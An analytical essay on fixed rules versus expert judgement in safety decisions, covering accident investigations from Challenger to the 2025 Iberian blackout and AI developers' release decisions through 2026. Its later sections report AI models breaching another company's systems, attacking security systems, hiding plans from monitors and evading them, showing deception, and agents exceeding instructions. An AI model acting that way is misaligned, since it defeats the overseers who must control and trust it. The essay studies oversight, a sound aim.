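A freeze can also cause failures. If developers keep writing code during a freeze, their changes pile up, and Google has seen a series of broken releases follow. If each change has a 2% chance of containing a fault, a release of 50 changes has a 64% chance of including at least one faulty change, which the team then has to find. Those 50 changes also form 1,225 pairs, any of which might interact badly.

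Error budgets suit frequent small failures better than rare cascades, because the release freeze they trigger comes only after the damage. The longest metastable failure that Huang and colleagues collected lasted over three days. At a 99.99% availability target, that is more than 80 years of allowed downtime.

Many companies rely on judgement instead, and send proposed changes to a panel called a change advisory board. *Streamlining change approval*, by DORA, a research programme that surveys software teams, reports that approval by people outside the team slows releases. DORA found no evidence that more formal outside review reduces the share of changes that fail. It recommends that teammates review each other's changes and that teams catch faults early with automated tests, which act as fixed limits when they block a release.

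Other evidence casts doubt on these boards. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a finding by Britain's financial regulator that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some rejected none in 2019. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is useless. If only 5% of changes are dangerous, a board that rejects 10% could catch them all. Teams may also improve or withdraw weak proposals before the board sees them. But when a board rejects nothing, it is hard to tell whether its review is more than a formality.

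Forrester's *The New Change Management* is more favourable to oversight in general. In its survey, effective change management was strongly associated with better availability, but sending every change to a board, regardless of risk, was not. A board that reviews only the riskiest changes might therefore be worth keeping.

None of these surveys assigned boards to companies at random, so they could miss a real benefit. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* notes that some companies set up boards after a series of failed releases. Suppose that without a board, 20% of changes would fail at those companies, compared with 10% elsewhere. A board that halved the failures would cut their rate to 10%, and a survey would show no difference between companies with and without boards.

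A brief fault and a three-day outage also count equally in the failure rate. A board that prevented one enormous outage every ten years would barely change the rate, even if that outage would have done more damage than all the others combined.

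## What accident investigations show

Rare disasters are hard to see in an average failure rate, but official investigators study them more closely than other failures. They can question witnesses and reconstruct what people knew at each moment. For five well-documented cascades, we can ask whether a rule covered the main decision, whether people followed it and what they believed at the time.

| Accident | Decision | Rule | Followed? | What people believed or saw |
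|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Cut the emergency cooling water | Never let the pressuriser fill | Yes | The reactor had too much water |
| Challenger, 1986 | Launch in freezing weather | No limit on joint temperature | Nothing to follow | A backup seal would hold |
| North American blackout, 2003 | Carry on without cutting demand | Return the grid to a secure state within 30 minutes | No | Nothing was seriously wrong |
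| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Send a data update to every customer at once | Release software in stages, but not data | Yes, as written | Automatic checks would catch errors |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Damp swings in power | Keep voltage below 435 kilovolts | Yes, until the collapse began | Voltage was within its range |

### Challenger and the missing limit

On 27 January 1986, the day before the space shuttle Challenger was due to launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol in Utah heard that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber O-rings. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to close a gap. In bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened, but at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

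The evening before Challenger's final launch, Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the joint temperature on the coldest previous flight. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA had no launch criterion for joint temperature, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed its booster project, objected to creating one on the eve of a launch after 24 successful flights. Mulloy said that with a 53°F limit, the shuttle might not fly until April.

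NASA had a limit of 40°F, but Mulloy applied it to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, thought this absurd. The boosters held so much propellant that several hours at 100 degrees below zero would cool it by only a few degrees. The reading satisfied the limit but gave no information about the seals.

Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation after discussing it privately for half an hour. Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, testified that NASA had always made Thiokol prove that its rockets were ready to fly. That night, he said, they had felt they had to prove that the rockets would fail, and they couldn't. Even if they had known exactly what would happen the next morning, they could not have proved that joints of this type always fail, because five of the six held, as Feynman pointed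 out at the hearings.

When nobody can prove either safety or danger, the decision depends on who has to provide the proof. The lightning criteria for rocket launches now require those who want to launch to prove that it is safe.

Because the limit was missing, information also failed to reach the people in charge. On launch morning, an ice inspection crew measured about 8°F (−13°C) near the bottom of the right booster but did not report it, because no launch criterion covered surface temperature. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The launch director added that they would not have launched if a 53°F criterion had been in force.

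A limit set at the temperature of the coldest earlier flight would not have stopped any launch before Challenger. A limit of 65°F would have stopped four. Those four flights returned safely, but all had heat damage to their O-rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights. If damage had been unrelated to temperature, the chance of finding it on all four of the coldest flights would have been about 0.3%.

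The managers missed this pattern because they looked only at the seven flights with damage, which were spread between 53°F and 75°F. They left out the 17 undamaged flights, all of which launched at 66°F or above. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident overstated the evidence when it concluded that damage was almost certain below 65°F. All four flights launched below that temperature had damage, but four flights are enough to establish only that the chance was above about 47%, at 95% confidence. Even so, counting all the flights would have given Thiokol's engineers the numbers NASA was asking for.

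### Waivers and gradual acceptance

NASA had put a formal stop on the boosters six months earlier. On a flight in April 1985, the main O-ring in a nozzle joint never sealed, and hot gas began to erode its backup. Mulloy imposed a "launch constraint" in response. He had the authority to lift it but was also responsible for having the boosters ready to fly, and he waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's. NASA's procedures required his office to tell more senior managers about the constraint, but those managers never learned of it. Five days before the launch, staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed, so it did not come up in the final reviews.

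NASA had also come to accept more damage. The original design allowed no erosion. When erosion appeared, engineers calculated that it could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, which left a margin of about 5%. On the April 1985 flight, one ring lost 0.171 inches, exceeding the calculated maximum because the calculation had assumed that the ring would seal. NASA blamed an inadequate leak check, raised the test pressure and kept flying.

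The leak check was probably causing damage. Air from the test blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and hot gas could later shoot through those holes. When NASA doubled the pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle damage rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 pounds it was 88%. Engineers at both organisations knew about the connection but wanted to be sure each joint passed its test.

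In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people gradually come to treat a departure from the design as normal. This happens because each step is small, nothing terrible follows, and the official paperwork records the risk as acceptable.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers gave in and agreed to the launch to please a major customer. Vaughan thought instead that most of those involved were following NASA's rules and its engineering culture, in which people were expected to support objections with data. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest for a delay, had admitted that he couldn't quantify the danger.

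If Vaughan is right, telling people to follow procedures more carefully would not have saved Challenger. But procedures required the constraint to be reported, and it was not, which is evidence against the view that people simply followed the rules.

A limit fixed before the first shuttle flight might have prevented the gradual acceptance of O-ring erosion. A rule grounding the fleet after any erosion would have stopped the shuttle after its second flight, in 1981, when erosion first appeared, but only if the people who wanted to keep flying could not waive it.

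### Three Mile Island and a rule that misled

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania followed a rule that helped to destroy the reactor core. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut their flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that, even with the valve open, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had not reduced the flow.

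The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that normally has steam at the top to cushion changes in pressure. If the tank fills, a small disturbance can cause a dangerous surge in pressure, so they were trained never to let that happen. In normal operation, a high level also meant that the reactor had plenty of water. But the leak was at the top of the pressuriser. As pressure fell, water in the reactor boiled and the steam pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose even though the reactor was losing water.

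Nothing in the control room made this clear. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. Separate instruments showed the temperature and pressure, but none indicated that the combination meant the water was boiling. Operators at another plant had made the same mistake in a similar event. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at the company that supplied both reactors had warned that this mistake could cause a serious accident, but the operators there received no new instructions.

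The pumps' automatic start was also a fixed rule, and it gave the right response without anyone understanding the accident, but the operators overrode it. Allowing them to increase the flow of water but never reduce it would have protected the core, though it could cause a pressure surge when the system really was full. Regulators later chose a better measurement, telling plants of this type to keep the pumps running until temperature and pressure together showed that the water was safely below boiling point.

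Before the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had concentrated on breaks in large pipes. These breaks develop so fast that only automatic equipment can respond, so the rules for them left operators few decisions. A small leak gives operators hours to act, which also gives them more time to make mistakes.

### The 2003 blackout and limits nobody was watching

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada and cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The task force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traced it to northern Ohio, where the power company FirstEnergy lost its alarm software at 2:14 p.m. The software gave no warning that it had failed, so the operators took the lack of alarms as a good sign.

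Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of the company's main lines sagged into trees and disconnected. All three were within their limits, carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated current, but those ratings were valid only if the trees had been trimmed.

Before the 2003 blackout, the electricity industry had a suitable rule that gave operators 30 minutes after losing a line to return the grid to a state in which it could survive the next loss. FirstEnergy's operators did not apply it because they didn't know they had lost the lines, and they discounted phone calls from neighbouring companies that had noticed trouble. The rule was also voluntary. *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (ACHR News, 2004) reported that the task force wanted mandatory standards with government oversight, which Congress provided for in 2005.

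At 4:05 a protective device disconnected one more line, Sammis–Star. The device acted as its settings required, responding to low voltage and heavy current, which usually indicate a short circuit, but there was none. Shepard (2003) reported in *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* that the disconnection closed a major route for power into northern Ohio and set off the wider cascade.

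The task force found that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then could have stopped the spread. That is about 2.4% of the demand the cascade eventually cut off. The cut would have been worthwhile even with only a 2.4% chance of a full cascade, assuming that harm is proportional to lost power and that the cut was certain to work. But it would have meant deliberately blacking out parts of two cities, and operators are unlikely to do that when their screens look normal. An automatic scheme that disconnected customers as the local voltage fell would not have relied on those screens.

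### The Iberian blackout and limits that left no margin

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal's schemes for automatically disconnecting customers could not prevent a total blackout. Voltage in Spain was too high, whereas in Ohio it had been too low. Lightly loaded lines push voltage up, so disconnecting customers can make an overvoltage worse.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, describes the first blackout of its kind in Europe. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. According to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts. All of these limits were protective, but the grid's was at most 5 kilovolts below the generators', so the network could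 be within its limit while some power plants were about to disconnect.

Earlier that day, power had begun to swing back and forth across the grid. The Spanish and French operators followed their joint protocol and damped the swings. Their measures also raised the voltage, which stayed within its permitted range. Voltage had been low during the swings, so operators had to disconnect some shunt reactors, which lower voltage. Staff had to switch these by hand, and by 12:32 they had only about 58% of the reactor capacity connected.

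The first large group of generators, supplying 355 megawatts, disconnected at 12:32:57. Groups supplying 727 and 928 megawatts followed at 12:33:16 and 12:33:17. Many of these plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss raised it further and caused more plants to disconnect. By 12:33:21 the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. By Digital Substation's figures, the three groups had supplied about 2,000 megawatts, roughly 8% of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that Spain lost.

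Voltage stayed within the limit until the cascade began, but other requirements were not met. Many generators' protection settings differed from the rules or didn't suit the grid's needs. Conventional plants had to stay close to a voltage-control target at least 75% of the time. Some did not, and faced no financial penalty. The rule also didn't specify how quickly they had to respond.

Most wind and solar plants adjusted their effect on voltage according to their own output, regardless of the grid's voltage. The American electricity research institute EPRI (2025) noted that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used this ability. The grid operator was due to start using it at the end of 2025.

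No controller could have stopped the cascade in its final 24 seconds, but the voltage had begun to vary significantly at 10:30, two hours earlier. That was enough time for people to act on a concern, even though no reading had crossed a limit.

### CrowdStrike and an exempt kind of update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small data file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but its customers' staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

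CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, found that the file made the security program look for a 21st input when it had received only 20. The company released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent data files to everyone at once, because they described new kinds of attack and customers needed them quickly. An automatic checker approved the faulty file because of a bug. Staff trusted the checker, partly because earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble.

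CrowdStrike followed its rule for staged releases, but the rule covered only one type of update, and another type could do just as much damage. If the company had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the roughly 8.5 million affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The delay would have left the rest with an hour's less protection. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for these files afterwards.

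Staged release of software can fail to catch a fault. Before its outage of 12 June 2025, Google Cloud had released faulty code region by region without any problem, because nothing had yet triggered it. A change to policy data then triggered the faulty code, and that data reached every region within seconds.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Each of these inquiries suggests a rule that would have helped, but the next accident may happen in a way that no rule covers. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are rare but inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot foresee or observe, as the leak and the pressuriser did at Three Mile Island. Tight coupling means that each step quickly leads to the next, leaving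 little time or room to recover. A university has only the first property, so a problem in one department seldom closes the others, while a dam has only the second and is simple enough to understand.

Perrow thought that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled place an impossible demand on management. Tight coupling requires staff to carry out fixed responses at once, without debate, while complexity requires them to use discretion, because whoever wrote the procedures did not foresee the situation. An organisation cannot train its staff to do both. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

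Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at Berkeley, studied "high-reliability organisations" that seemed to combine fixed procedures with expert judgement, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, detailed procedures govern routine work. When landings become hectic, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, regardless of rank, and even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing. In one well-known case, a seaman reported losing a tool on the deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. Aircraft already in the air had to divert to bases on land until the crew found it, and the next day the seaman received a commendation.

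A carrier's crew works with fixed rules and a one-way override that anyone may use. Commending people who use the override matters as much as the formal right to do so, because people who expect blame for a false alarm will hesitate to raise any alarm.

Experts may also raise an objection too vaguely. On the morning of Challenger's launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found this statement ambiguous, and NASA's managers had not taken it as a vote against launching. Ice did not cause the accident, but the managers had missed a real objection. NASA could have removed the doubt by asking each contractor for a yes or no and treating any other answer as a no.

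Aircraft carriers may be a poor model for power grids and reactors. Carrier crews, like ward nurses, get constant practice with quick feedback, and a false alarm does little harm.

Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near-accidents in the archives, although there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion and the public record seemed to support high reliability theory. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure, probably a bear, that was climbing a fence, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving a car onto the runway and flashing its lights. Sagan judged that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better.

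Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory are both hard to refute. Perrow, who proposed the first, expects accidents to be rare, so a decade without one does not count against his theory. If a high-reliability organisation has a disaster, defenders of the second theory can say that the organisation was no longer highly reliable.

The five accidents fit Perrow's account to different degrees. Three Mile Island and the Iberian blackout arose from interactions that few people had foreseen. Challenger did not. Engineers had predicted the failure of the joint the night before the launch, so Perrow never counted it as a normal accident. Better rules and a stronger right to object would help most in cases like Challenger. In the others, loosening the coupling may help more, for example by leaving a wider gap between a grid's voltage limit and the point where generators disconnect, because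 it gives rules more time to take effect and people more time to act.

### What investigators cannot see

Knowing how an accident ended changes how people judge the decisions that led to it. In Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, people who learned the outcome of a historical episode rated that outcome more likely than others did, and believed they would have expected it anyway. A 53°F limit might not have stopped Challenger, though NASA's launch director may sincerely have believed it would have. Mulloy had waived a launch constraint on the same boosters for flight after flight, so a new limit might have been waived too.

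Investigators may also have a stake in the result. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had a member on the panel that studied the Iberian blackout, and the company denied any wrongdoing when the final report came out, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. The panel had safeguards against bias. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists 49 members, including national regulators, led by two people from unaffected grid operators. The panel also had no mandate to assign blame, which probably made companies more willing to share data but left open who should have acted differently.

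A bigger problem is that investigators study only the decisions that ended badly. Suppose engineers object before 100 of 1,000 launches and managers overrule them every time. Five of the launches end in disaster, four of them after an objection.

| | Launches | Disasters | Risk per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an objection | 100 | 4 | 1 in 25 |
| No objection | 900 | 1 | 1 in 900 |

Investigators would find an overruled objection in 80% of the disasters and might conclude that managers should always listen. In this example the objections are a strong warning, but investigators can't tell that from the disasters alone. If the engineers had objected before 800 of the 1,000 launches, an objection would also have preceded about 80% of disasters by chance. To tell these cases apart, investigators need the records of the safe launches. NASA and Thiokol made the same mistake when they left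 out the flights with undamaged O-rings.

No commission investigates a successful stop, such as the one that followed a meteorologist's extra balloon reading in California in 1985. Accident reports therefore contain many examples of rules that failed and experts who were wrong or ignored, but very few of rules or experts preventing harm.

Near-miss reports show how people recovered as well as how they failed, though nobody knows what share of close calls they cover. NASA, for example, runs a confidential system through which pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes and close calls. These reports help only if someone acts on them. Before Three Mile Island, an engineer who had learned of the danger from a near miss warned about the emergency pumps, but nobody acted on the warning before the accident.

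## Release decisions by AI developers since 2023

Since 2023, several AI developers have published safety policies and then announced what they decided about each major model. Outsiders can therefore compare the decisions with the policies even when nothing went wrong. This record is less one-sided than that of accident investigators, who rarely study risky decisions that ended well.

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on these frameworks when they wrote their own rules.

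### How a capability threshold works

A company writing a safety framework starts with a possible catastrophe, such as an attack on a country's power grid, and describes a model ability that would make it much more likely. The company then lists the safeguards that a model with this ability would need. Staff test each new model, and if it has the ability, the company must put the safeguards in place before going further.

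OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, because it could do harm even if OpenAI never releases it. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

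This is much looser than a 16% limit on hydrogen. People have to judge how many systems count as "many", whether the tests represent real targets, and whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership on the last point. The 2025 version of the framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly discloses that it is doing so.

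Developers also have to test models before they become dangerous. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would retest a model whenever its effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. The company aimed to set the warning level low enough that a model reaching it would still need about six times more compute to become dangerous. A model that passed one test would then still be below the dangerous level at the next, and training could continue during testing. This margin works only if ability grows predictably with computation and the tests can still distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

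### Anthropic's implied pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put the next level of safeguards in place before a model needed them. The promise was meant to give people a reason to prepare in advance, like the government's refusal to build levees on the flood plain.

The promise had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund found that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this if any rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Competition is strongest when several companies approach a threshold together, so the broader exception would probably have applied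 when pausing would have most weakened Anthropic's competitive position.

The policy had its first serious test in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards. These were meant to stop people from using the model to help make chemical or biological weapons, and to make the trained model harder to steal. Anthropic adopted them because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, although it had not established that the model was over the threshold. The burden of proof was therefore on anyone claiming the model was safe, as it is under the lightning criteria for rocket launches.

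Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, thinks ASL-3 made Anthropic's models harder to misuse for weapons. Blocking dangerous requests required work from many departments, including those that ran the servers, answered complaints about harmless requests being blocked, and dealt with companies that resold the model. These departments had different priorities, and a published goal gave them a reason to cooperate.

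The security requirements of ASL-3 were less clear. Some staff believed they included protection even against a technically skilled employee with authorised access to the model, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others believed they did not cover such employees. Anthropic could be far from compliant under the first reading but comfortably compliant under the second.

Nobody knows whether Anthropic's caution in May 2025 was necessary. Nine months later, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, found that AI assistance made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, and later models are more capable.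 Anthropic's safeguards may have been a response to a false alarm, but if so the consequences were fairly minor, because the company could adopt them and still release the model.

### Staff surveys in place of tests

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerned AI research. A model would cross it if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company first relied mainly on automated tests in which models attempted research tasks. As models improved, they scored so high that the tests could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the threshold.

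Anthropic then asked 18 staff who used Claude Opus 4.5 heavily whether it had crossed the threshold. None thought it had, according to the model's system card, the safety document published with it in November 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a similar survey. None of the 16 participants believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

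These employees had an advantage over most expert panels, because they used the models every day for the kind of work in question and could see their mistakes. But they shared an employer, a set of tools and a financial interest in the answer. If the correlation between their errors was 0.5, an average of 16 of their opinions would have been about as reliable as an average of two independent ones. They may also have known that a "yes" would oblige the company to show in writing that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Outside experts would have felt less of that pressure but known the models less well.

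Anthropic removed this threshold 19 days after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. A model reaches the new threshold if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The old policy used this definition for the next threshold up. The new threshold is no easier to measure than the one it replaced, because someone has to estimate how fast research would have gone without the model.

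### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

The new threshold was part of version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, which also ended the promise to pause. Anthropic argued mainly that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The new version also turned safeguards that Anthropic had promised to adopt alone, such as protecting its models from theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry.

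Karnofsky also objected to the rule's effect inside the company. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have forced a pause that could do Anthropic great damage, so Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. Karnofsky doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but wanted to remove it before it did.

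The next thresholds also required safeguards that Karnofsky thought nobody could build in time. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross those thresholds within two years. To protect a model against the best-resourced governments by then, the company would have had to halt development, perhaps for years, or restrict it almost as severely. Staff had worked urgently towards ASL-3, but the next level seemed so remote that they had little idea what to do first. Karnofsky concluded that a target motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable.

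Karnofsky's most important argument concerns the wide gap that can exist between failing to show that a model is safe and showing that it is dangerous. In an invented example, a company accepts a 1% chance that a criminal who gets help from its model will succeed, and testers playing the criminal fail in all 50 of their attempts. By the rule of three, the true chance could still be as high as 6%, so the company can't show that the model is acceptable. But 50 failures won't convince a government or a rival that the model is dangerous either. To support the 1% figure, the testers would need to fail about 300 times without a success, and each attempt might take weeks.

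Under the old policy, a company in that gap would have to pause. Karnofsky expected models to stay in that gap for a long time, and thought that a company that paused alone would look alarmist and encourage its competitors. Karnofsky could imagine circumstances that would justify a unilateral pause, but doubted that anyone could define them in advance.

Williams and Freund set out the case against the change. The promise made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would have been a believable warning because it would have been expensive. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report while defending the release would attract much less attention. Other companies might weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic as an excuse. Some people felt misled, because they had thought the promise was binding and Anthropic had not corrected them. If the problem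 is that no company can stop alone, Anthropic should have lobbied harder for laws that bind them all.

In the earlier model of pressure, the invented experts missed 2% of dangerous systems with no pressure and 16% with a bias of 2. Suppose that removing the pause removes the pressure entirely, but the company now sometimes goes ahead with a system that it knows is dangerous. It lets fewer dangerous systems through than before only if it goes ahead in less than about 14% of those cases. Karnofsky's argument therefore holds only if the company nearly always stops voluntarily when it finds danger, or would have broken its promise anyway.

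Williams and Freund lean towards the second possibility. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, but they came to prefer honesty about pausing to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also valued what Anthropic added. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that explains why it decided to proceed and also covers unreleased models if they pose significant extra risk. A public Roadmap lists non-binding safety goals. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a significant effort to match any competitor's better ones where the cost is similar.

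These reports are only as reliable as the company's own assessment. Outside review is required only when a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. If pressure distorts risk assessment, having outsiders do the assessment would be another way to reduce the distortion, and would not require dropping the pause. Karnofsky wanted regular outside reviews soon but considered them experimental, partly because many possible reviewers have personal or financial ties to Anthropic's staff.

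### August 2026: a stop under a written threshold

Karnofsky did not believe that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Less than six months later, OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model. On 6 August, the company concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would be slower until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

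The written threshold was only part of the reason OpenAI slowed down. Another of its unreleased models had recently breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes this pause and a longer hold on the largest planned training run. Nobody outside the company can say how much the threshold alone would have slowed it down.

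OpenAI also introduced a small bright-line rule for its own laboratories. When its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The people on duty still use their judgement, but the time limit makes pausing the default when they are unsure. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

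On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. A public benchmark had been little help in measuring Astra's capabilities because the model scored 100% and OpenAI was concerned that it had seen the material in training. The company built a newer test with 20 cases and had experts try the model on well-defended software.

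The same announcement said that Astra's safeguards now reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported that the release was gradual and began with businesses. OpenAI limited access to the strongest cybersecurity functions.

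The framework obliged OpenAI to respond once it suspected that Astra was over the threshold, but it set no numerical standard for the safeguards. OpenAI's own experts decided when the safeguards were sufficient, and some of their evidence was encouraging. In one set of tests with very hard tasks, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported a step backwards. Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released Astra anyway because other tests showed better behaviour overall.

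Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also raise false alarms, slowing or stopping legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. This is much less disruptive than withholding the model from everyone, and the affected customers can complain, so OpenAI should learn fairly quickly where the safeguards are too strict. It may learn much less about misuse that they fail to catch.

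OpenAI was meanwhile rewriting its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dated from 2023, and that models were only then reaching the critical thresholds it described. Revising a rule just as it starts to apply may correct mistakes that only experience could reveal, or it may make the rule easier to satisfy. In this case OpenAI was adding requirements, such as stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

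### September 2026: a stop without one

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The model also showed what the company considered high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

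| | GPT-6 Astra, August | GPT-6.1 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | What the model could do | What the model tended to do |
| Published threshold cited | Critical, for cybersecurity | None |
| Evidence | Security tests and expert assessments | Alignment tests and researchers' concerns |
| Outcome | Slower development, then release with more safeguards | No release |

The word "bar" suggests a fixed standard, and OpenAI may have had one internally. It had already introduced behaviour tests that could block a model from internal use. But Jain gave no score or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed a fixed rule or experts looked at mixed results and decided against it. If the experts decided, they acted as a one-way override should, by adding a stop that no published threshold required.

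OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is good evidence that judgement inside a company can stop a release under commercial pressure. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models in response. A week earlier, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models after AI agents exceeded their instructions. Astra 6.1 is still a single case, and outsiders don't know how many other models were approved despite similar worries.

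Jackson approved of the decision but objected to OpenAI being the one to make it. Companies have strong financial reasons to release the best model they can, and those that are behind have even more reason to ignore warnings. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide which are safe enough. Some people suspected the announcement was meant to attract attention and investors, but Jackson thought this unlikely because investors had been reacting badly to safety concerns.

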